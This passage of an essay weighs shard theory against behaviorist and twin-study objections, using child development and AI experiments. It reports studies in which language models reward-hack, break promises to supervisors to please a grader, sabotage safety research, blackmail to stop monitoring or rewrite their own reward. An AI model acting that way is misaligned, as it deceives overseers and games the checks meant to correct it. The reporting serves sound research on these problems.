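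This is a fair criticism of Thorndike, who thought consequences act on the bond between a situation and a response. It is less fair to later behaviorists, since Skinner counted thoughts as behavior and Aronfreed argued in 1968 that anxiety can attach to a child's thoughts about what she is doing. Turner knew that "radical behaviorism" included thoughts, but complained that it had not broken them into parts or explained how credit assignment selects among them.

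Practical behaviorists had also noticed that animals form ideas about what their trainers want. Karen Pryor, who trained dolphins and wrote *Don't Shoot the Dog*, described a mare whose trainer was rewarding her for pricking her ears. The mare seemed to know that the reward involved her ears, and she rotated them one at a time and flopped them sideways until she found the right position. Pryor and her colleagues also rewarded two dolphins only for behavior they had not been rewarded for before. The dolphins began to invent tricks, which meant the trainers had strengthened something more general than any one movement.

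A later experiment with a language model, a program that produces text, supports Turner's claim that training can strengthen thoughts separately from outward acts. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the experimenters removed every response in which the model cheated and trained it only on honest ones. The written reasoning in these honest responses discussed cheating more than usual. After training, the model was more likely to cheat, although someone who looked only at the final answers would have expected the opposite.

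Knowing what credit assignment picks out in a child is much harder. Turner's word "judges" does not mean that the child decides what was responsible. Seligman's dislike of béarnaise sauce, for example, lasted even after he stopped blaming the sauce for his illness. If reinforcement acts on whatever the brain treats as responsible, psychologists need a way to identify it other than waiting to see what the child does next.

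### One reward and two motives

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a girl is playing with a toy while her friend cries and her mother watches. Let x₁ be 1 if she notices her friend crying and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if she notices her mother watching and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each cue inclines her to share. Her probability of sharing is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

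where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. She happens to share, and gets a reward of 1. A simple policy-gradient rule for a rewarded act changes each weight by the step size, times the reward, times (1 − p), times the cue. With a step size of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

The next day her friend cries while her mother is out. If the girl shares again and her friend's smile gives her another reward of 1, only w₁ rises, from 0.25 to about 0.47.

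| What she notices | Chance of sharing at first | After the first reward | After the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend crying and mother watching | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Friend crying only | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mother watching only | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the first reward, she is equally likely to share for either cue alone. The reward has made sharing more likely, but it has not settled whether she is learning to respond to her friend or to her mother. Even a hundred more rewards with both cues present would not settle this, because both weights would rise together. The weights begin to differ only on the second day.

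Turner's point about thoughts changes the first step. If the girl was so absorbed in her friend's crying that she never noticed her mother, x₂ was 0 even though her mother was in the room, and only w₁ would have risen. Two girls could therefore share at the same moment and receive the same smile but learn different things.

Behaviorists already had most of this in the idea of stimulus control. In 1961 the psychologist George Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, then showed them the triangle and the red background separately. One pigeon pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at the red. The same training had put their pecking under the control of different cues, and Reynolds showed this without a theory of what the pigeons were thinking. A psychologist could test the girl the same way by seeing whether she shares when her friend cries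 and no adult is there.

But the weights in this example link cues to a single act, and a motive involves more than that. Suppose her friend is crying because he has scraped his knee, and he doesn't want the toy. A girl who has learned only to share when she hears crying will offer it anyway. If she wants him to feel better, she may fetch a bandage, even though nobody has ever rewarded her for that. If she wants to please her mother, she may check what her mother wants her to do. Shard theory can describe these differences because it lets past rewards shape how a child evaluates plans. Stimulus control alone can't describe them, though Tolman's behaviorism, which included internal maps, came closer.

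### Cheese in the corner

Researchers can look inside a machine for such motives. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), with Turner as senior author, did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a neural network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in on-screen mazes. A neural network is a program containing many numbers that training adjusts, about 3.5 million in this case. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. As with the crying friend and the watching mother, training therefore rewarded "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" alike.

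When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the place where the paths divided, predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the network was more likely to go for cheese that was close by on the screen, even if walls made the route long.

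The maze statistics fit shard theory's claim that a learner can acquire several goals and that context affects which one prevails. They also fit stimulus control, which predicts that a more prominent cue will have more influence, so they do not favor either account.

Mini and colleagues then looked at how the network processes a maze. About halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers, which they called channels. Eleven of these appeared to track the cheese. They replaced the numbers in those eleven with numbers from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the network to a different part of the maze by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in the channels.

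The researchers could not steer the network to every location, however, and moving the real cheese worked better than changing all eleven channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. It is also unclear whether they had found a motive. Convincing a hungry man that there is bread in the cellar changes where he goes by changing his beliefs, not his hunger. Changing the channels may similarly have altered where the network represented the cheese without altering what made it go there.

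Millidge had raised a related doubt. Shard theory seems to require fairly separate circuits, each favoring some behavior, but a network might do everything with one tangled circuit that every reward adjusts slightly. A follow-up to the maze study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, gives this doubt some support. It describes a smaller network that had to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The network used the same channels for every target, at different strengths, and adding a constant to every number in one layer could switch its target from the blue key to the green one.

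After the experimenters removed the locks, the network could go straight to the gem, but it still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. A behaviorist would see this as a habit that persisted after it stopped being useful. Shard theorists could say that the network had come to value blue keys, but they define value so broadly that the two descriptions are hard to tell apart.

### When trained systems pursue reward

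Turner's claim that reward does not become a learner's main goal has been the most disputed part of this work. One objection is that a simple learning rule can produce a learner more complex than the rule. For example, a network might repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, while its trainers occasionally switch which one that is. If the network has a memory of its recent rewards, training can teach it to change levers after several failures, and it will keep doing this after training has stopped and its weights are fixed. It then adjusts its choices to wherever the reward is, which it could not do if it had only learned a habit of pulling the left lever.

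More direct evidence comes from language models, which companies train partly by having an automated grader score their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what it believes the grader will reward, even if the company wants something else. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training.

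The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read about a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other read documents with these preferences reversed. The same researchers explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a single copy would not be enough, because reading about a preference might make it more prominent or lead the model to assume that everyone shares it. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

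| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training across a set of coding tasks, though more on some tasks than others. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

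These results are a problem for the view that reward only ever strengthens an interest in the task itself, but less clearly a problem for Turner. He had defined a "reward optimizer" as a learner that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, and he had expected trained systems to acquire some weaker interest in reward. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The o3 versions were following a grader's presumed preferences, which is more like working out what a parent will praise than like controlling one's own brain chemistry.

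Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward can strengthen thoughts about reward only if a learner already has them, and that a learner wouldn't have them early in training. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. By 2025 he thought a system was more likely to pursue reward directly than he had thought in 2022, although he still did not expect this to happen spontaneously.

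His original argument still applies to babies and their brain circuits, but not to approval, which children notice very early. A girl may want her mother's smile long before she can say why sharing is good. On shard theory's own principles, reward could strengthen that wish as easily as her concern for her friend.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why training alone may not determine an AI system's motives. A system might earn high reward because it wants reward, because it wants influence for some other purpose, or because it has several separate motives that each work in their own context. If all of these lead to the same behavior in training, which one the system ends up with depends on other factors, such as its inclinations before training and which motive is simplest to learn.

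The essay also gives a reason why varied training may favor a general motive over many particular ones. Suppose a mother rewards her daughter once for sharing, once for tidying up and once for telling the truth. The girl could have a separate motive for each act, as well as a general wish to please her mother that favors all three. If every weight starts at 0 and follows the same rule as before, the wish to please ends at about 0.66 because all three rewards strengthen it, while each particular motive is strengthened only once and ends at 0.25 or less. The wish to please loses some of this advantage if other people also reward the girl when her mother isn't involved.

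## The old objections applied to shard theory

Shard theory explains a girl's honesty by her past rewards, as Skinner did, so it may be open to the objections that other psychologists raised against him and the Yale group. Pope and Turner can answer some of these objections better than the behaviorists could, but they do no better on moral stages.

### Sunflowers and circularity

Behaviorists often inferred a reinforcer from the behavior it was supposed to explain. Shard theory can avoid this problem because its reward is a signal in the brain, which an experimenter could in principle record before seeing what a person learns from it. The reward is even easier to identify in a trained network, since a programmer writes it and anyone can look it up.

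Nobody records a child's reward signals from birth, so Pope and Turner usually have to guess what they were. In their original essay, they addressed the worry that such guesses could explain anything. They imagined a claim that people become timid near tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. Most people's rewards involving sunflowers came from looking at or walking among them, which would not have strengthened timid thoughts. Shard theory therefore gives no reason to expect the effect, and Pope and Turner concluded that it doesn't explain everything.

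Pope and Turner's example of timidity near sunflowers shows less than they hoped, because readers already know that the claim is false. Suppose a survey found that people were timid near sunflowers. A shard theorist could point out that a toddler in a field of sunflowers can't see her parents, and that holding somebody's hand there has often brought relief. That sounds about as convincing as Pope and Turner's explanation of why people help a drowning child nearby but not a starving one abroad. The theory rules out values that have no matching history of reward, but this excludes very little when nobody knows the history.

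When a reader asked what predictions could prove shard theory wrong, a co-author replied that the theory does not rule out wide ranges of values or actions, since the right history of rewards could produce many different ones. He thought it would be easier to refute the theory's assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement.

That is a reasonable position for a theory of learning, but experimenters then have to control the history before they look at the result. To test whether thanking people for helping by mail makes distance matter less to them, they would have to choose who gets thanked. But stimulus control predicts the same result as shard theory, so the experiment would test reinforcement in general more than shards. Even with the maze network, whose history they knew exactly, the researchers had to run thousands of mazes before they could say when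 it would go to the cheese rather than the corner.

Shard theory therefore partly answers the charge of circularity. It names a reinforcer that someone could identify independently, but its explanations of human values still mostly work backward from those values. This conclusion rests on argument alone, because Pope and Turner did not test their explanations on people.

### Twins and the blank slate

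In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory had revived the view of the mind as a blank slate. Pope and Turner assume that babies have some inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar, but Miller pointed out that even the most radical behaviorists had accepted a few of these. He thought a few crude rewards left far too little to heredity, and his main evidence came from twin studies.

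Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers measure how much the twins in each kind of pair resemble each other, and then divide the variation among people into three parts. One part goes with genes (A), one goes with growing up in the same family (C), and the third is everything else, including errors of measurement (E). In the simplest version, identical twins should correlate at A + C and fraternal twins at A/2 + C, so

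A = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

If identical twins' scores for helpfulness correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, A would be 0.50, C would be 0 and E would be 0.50. Geneticists call A the heritability of the trait.

These invented figures are close to what studies usually find. A 2015 meta-analysis covering more than 14 million pairs of twins put the average heritability of 17,804 traits at 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Miller added that political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too. He also argued that if genes only set up a baby's rewards and experience does the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. Heritability often rises instead, as one study found for children's helpful behavior between the ages of two and seven.

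Pope and Turner answered that they had never meant to defend a blank slate. Pope said he had not studied behavior genetics much, but guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He regarded shard theory as an account of how genes influence values. It made no strong prediction about the size of that influence, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

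The twin evidence is compatible with this reply, because a heritability figure doesn't show how genes influence a trait. *Heritability*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. In a society that despised red hair, families would neglect red-haired children, schools would discriminate against them, and many would get low test scores. Genes for red hair would then look like genes for low intelligence. Rewards could work similarly. If adults smile more at pretty children, those children may learn to enjoy company, and a twin study would count their sociability as heritable even though they had learned it.

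A heritable trait can also change a great deal. Why Evolution Is True (2021), a blog about biology, notes that average height in Japan rose by three to four inches in about thirty years. Because twin studies usually compare people within one culture, they can't show how much that culture has taught everyone in it.

Byrnes, whose picture of the brain Pope and Turner had largely adopted, also had an explanation for rising heritability. Suppose a girl's inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appeal to her. She won't discover this in a sheltered childhood where nobody holds such views, but as she gets older she will meet more people and ideas and be more likely to find the ones that suit her. This is plausible, and it removes the conflict between the age trend and learning by reward. But Byrnes admitted he did not know what inborn reward could attract someone to authoritarianism.

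Miller and Turner also disagreed about what genes can build. Turner argued that genes can't specify a circuit that responds only when a person thinks about death, for the same reason that they can't attach feelings to the idea of lying. Miller replied that we can't imagine how genes build a hand either, but they do. He said genes never have to locate an idea in an adult's brain, as long as they guide development in a way that usually leads people to avoid dying. Turner agreed that evolution had made people afraid when death seems likely, but thought it had done so less directly. He doubted that anyone could tell from ordinary behavior which of them was right.

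Pope described one of these less direct means on AXRP. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that imitates a severe lack of salt. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, though they had never had a good experience with it. Pope attributed this to an inborn circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, and said that a rat's genes can make whatever predicts salt attractive when its body runs short.

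This explanation is ingenious, but it leaves less for reinforcement to explain, because shards come from past rewards and the rats' sudden interest in the sprayer did not. If inborn circuits can produce such an interest in salt, they might also produce some moral concerns, and shard theory gives no way of telling which. It also gives no reason to expect rats to connect illness with a taste more readily than with a light, as Garcia's rats did.

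The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how genes could influence a trait like how often people pray. Pope thought this was one of the harder cases. He suggested that genes might make awe more rewarding to some people than to others, and that religious gatherings often produce awe. Before preferring his explanation to Miller's, we would need to measure how rewarding people find awe and show that the differences run in families and correlate with how often people pray.

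Shard theory can accommodate the twin evidence, which partly answers the objection that it treats the child as a blank slate. The evidence of genetic influence is strong, but the claim that genes shape values mainly through reward rests on argument.

### What parents can reward

The Yale psychologists treated parents as the main source of a child's rewards, but researchers had trouble linking how parents discipline their children to how the children turn out. Twin and adoption studies add to this difficulty because their estimates of the effect of shared environment (C) on adult personality are usually near zero. This means that two unrelated children adopted into the same home grow up to be hardly more alike than strangers.

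Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that this is what we should expect if people learn by reinforcement. In his view, a child's own brain computes the child's rewards, and the mistake was to assume that parents control them.

Suppose a father tells his daughter to apologize to her brother. She may enjoy thinking that her father is being unfair. The enjoyment immediately rewards that exact thought, and could do so 3,000 times a day, to use Byrnes's illustrative figure. Her father praises her a few times a day at most. He can't see what she is thinking, so he may praise her apology while she is planning her revenge. She may also find his praise embarrassing, in which case it isn't a reward.

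Byrnes also rejects the idea that children learn their values early and then keep them. He thinks a child learns what suits her with her parents, something else with her friends, and something else again as an adult. As evidence, he mentions that parents' influence fades when children grow up, that most Americans changed their minds about gay marriage within a few decades, and that people can behave differently with their families than with their friends. He allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

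This answers the objection about parents better than the Yale group could. It also fits the trials of parent training, which mostly measured behavior at home. But the twin evidence mostly concerns families in developed countries, leaving out severe poverty, and Byrnes himself makes an exception for serious abuse and neglect. We also can't predict from a figure for adult personality whether a four-year-old will leave a toy alone.

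Parents may matter in ways that C doesn't capture. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* points out that if parents treat their children differently and so make them less alike, their influence counts toward E. Byrnes replies in *Heritability* that when researchers measured such differences in treatment directly, they could not distinguish the effects from zero. He also notes, as Bell had, that a difficult child may provoke her parents into being strict. If the strictness then affected her, twin studies would count the effect as heritability, because it began with her genes.

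However, Byrnes's argument makes internalization harder to explain. If people keep adjusting to whatever rewards them now, a girl who was honest because her parents praised her should stop being honest when they are no longer there to praise her. Byrnes could say that some honest thoughts are rewarding in themselves, as he says of defiant ones. But he says the inborn reward that would make defiance enjoyable is currently unknown to science, and honesty would need a similar one. Psychologists can watch parents praise a child, but they have much more trouble observing which thoughts the child finds rewarding, so the problem of circularity returns.

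Pope and Turner place more weight on early learning, because a child's existing shards influence what she does next and therefore what she can learn from. A girl who has come to enjoy helping will look for chances to help and be rewarded for it more often. A reader of Byrnes's essay similarly argued that a person who starts in one direction may never have the experiences that would have changed her. If early rewards matter so much, we might expect children raised in the same home to resemble each other more than they do. Shard theory can explain why they don't if the important rewards are small accidents, such as a friend's smile at the right moment, which differ even between twins. Twin studies would count such accidents in E, but E also includes measurement error, so these studies can't confirm that the accidents matter.

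Shard theory thus answers the objection about parental control but makes a lasting conscience harder to explain. The twin data support the claim that parents have little lasting influence on personality. Byrnes argues for an explanation of why this is so, but he offers no measurements of children's inner rewards.

### Stages and arguments

Pope and Turner did not try to explain why Kohlberg's boys went through the moral stages in order. In their juice example, though, learning does follow an order, because a baby has to be able to represent juice she can't see before she can turn around to get it. By the same reasoning, a child can't value fairness among people in general until she can think about people in general.

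This is close to Kohlberg's own explanation. But the order in the juice example comes from what the baby has learned to predict, not from the rewards. A shard theorist would have to work out which moral ideas depend on which others, and would probably repeat much of Kohlberg's work. A summary of the theory by the AI researcher Lawrence Chan also includes the claim that people's values depend heavily on the order of their experiences and relatively little on the structure of their brains. Taken alone, that claim suggests children with different upbringings should follow different sequences, but the Turkish and Taiwanese boys followed the same one.

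Like earlier behaviorist accounts, shard theory is compatible with a fixed order of moral stages but would not have led anyone to predict one.

It does better with reasons. In 2024, a critic objected that shard theory is mainly about conditioning and neglects top-down influences, such as deliberate plans. The critic accepted that rewards affect us before we have time to deliberate. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people searched for colored circles, some of which earned them money. The colors that had earned money in the past caught their attention, especially in people whose brains released more dopamine. But someone who automatically reaches for juice may remember that it belongs to a coworker, or that she is on a diet, and stop. If she has heard that diets are bad for mental health, she may change her mind again. The critic thought most of the ideas behind such long-term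 plans come from what other people tell or show us, and few from our own rewards.

Pope and Turner's account includes planning, so a reason can affect a decision by changing what someone expects. Suppose the man in the playroom tells the girl that the fire engine is a birthday present for his son. She can now imagine the boy opening a box with a broken toy in it. If she already cares about other children's feelings, she may leave the engine alone even though no one has rewarded her for doing so. Mowrer's theory could not explain this, because reaching for the engine would feel the same in her arm as it did before the man told her.

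It is less clear whether an argument can give her a value she didn't have. If she and her friends are excluding a classmate, her sister might say, "You'd hate it if they did that to you." Imagining this might make the girl feel bad enough to invite the classmate that day. But for the change to last, shard theory seems to require that the invitation be rewarded, perhaps by the classmate's smile or the girl's own relief, so her sister's argument could only prompt the invitation.

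That may be how it happens, but a clever excuse for excluding the classmate could also earn rewards, such as her friends' laughter, and the theory doesn't distinguish a good argument from a bad one that is rewarded equally. Kohlberg thought people change partly because they notice that their own reasoning is inadequate. Pope's idea that people form preferences about their own preferences could allow for this, if the girl has come to dislike her own inconsistency. Pope did not explain how a child comes to dislike it, or why she would dislike it about fairness but tolerate it elsewhere.

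Shard theory therefore partly answers the objection about reasons. The conclusions about both stages and reasons rest on argument alone, because none of these writers tested whether children's values change in the way shard theory would require.

### What the reward was for

The boys in Parke's experiments were less affected by the timing of punishment when they knew why they should leave a toy alone. Turner's version of reinforcement should explain this better than Mowrer's, because it allows the same reward to strengthen different thoughts in different people. AI researchers have tested something similar on language models by giving them the same training but different explanations of what it was for.

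The experiments concern reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to write a working program might make the program quit before the tests can run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks also behaved worse in unrelated ways, such as reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging AI safety research. But when the researchers told a model during training that hacking was acceptable, it learned to hack without behaving worse in these other ways.

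In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. In one version, they also told the model that hacking counted as good behavior in this case. Afterward they scored the model on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations with an AI auditor, and two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

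They trained the model five times with each set of instructions. Without the extra sentence, the models that learned to hack averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across the ten scores, noticeably worse than models that had not learned to hack. With the sentence, models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

Similarly, a girl who wins a card game by bluffing is rewarded for deceiving people. She probably won't become more inclined to lie to her mother if she knows that bluffing is part of the game, but she might if nobody has told her this and she thinks she has cheated successfully.

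A behaviorist could explain the models' behavior by stimulus control. The extra sentence was present in training but not in the later tests, so perhaps the models had learned to misbehave only when they saw it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had already found evidence against this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate code with hidden security flaws, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Telling it during training that it was malicious, or that its code often contained subtle errors, largely prevented the malicious answers. A similar instruction that mentioned only writing code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Either could have served as a cue, so the instruction's meaning must have mattered.

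Tan and colleagues also found that an instruction can affect one learned behavior without affecting another. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

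The earlier calculation about sharing shows how this might work with rewards. In that example, the first reward raised the weight on the friend's crying by 0.25. If the girl's mother also tells her to share, and this adds 2 to the sum, her probability of sharing is already σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The same reward then raises the weight on the crying by only 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, because the instruction had already made her likely to share. Freedman's severe threat may have worked similarly, since it gave boys enough reason to leave the robot alone at the time but taught them little that lasted. But the calculation is only an analogy for what happens in a language model or a boy.

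Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that hacking was acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents describing hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described hacking favorably, and kept doing so when they argued with it. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, these four runs would all score higher than the other five by chance about once in 126 times.

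Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and bad behavior. In another test, they taught it a new link, that reward hackers prefer to judge acts by their consequences. After this model learned to hack, it judged acts this way more often. The documents could therefore add an association, though in this case they failed to remove one. Hartshorne and May had found a similar gap between what children said and what they did, so it is not surprising that a model can defend a belief without learning from later rewards as if it held that belief.

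The results on instructions are not entirely settled. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of problems, and they mention that Golechha and colleagues also tried to repeat the Anthropic study and found no measurable benefit from the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that telling a treated model "You write insecure code", a sentence not used in its training, could still bring out malicious answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common remedies can hide such behavior until something in the context triggers it.

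The comparison with children is looser still. Unlike a four-year-old, a language model has read a vast amount of text in which cheats tend to be bad people. The instruction gave the model permission to do something that earned a reward, while Parke gave his boys a reason to avoid something he had punished. Tan and colleagues trained their models by imitation, without reward. A researcher can also repeat the same sentence to a model on every trial, which few parents could do with a child.

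Shard theory has more experimental support on this objection than on the other old ones, though the experiments were done on machines. They fit its claim that a learner's understanding of why it was rewarded affects what it becomes. The theory still answers the objection only in part, because it did not predict that one sentence in the instructions would work better than 56,000 documents. Aronfreed had much the same problem when he needed to know how a girl had understood her father's shout. Psychologists could test the claim in children by rewarding them for bluffing at cards, telling only half of them that bluffing is part of the game, and seeing which children later lie about something else.
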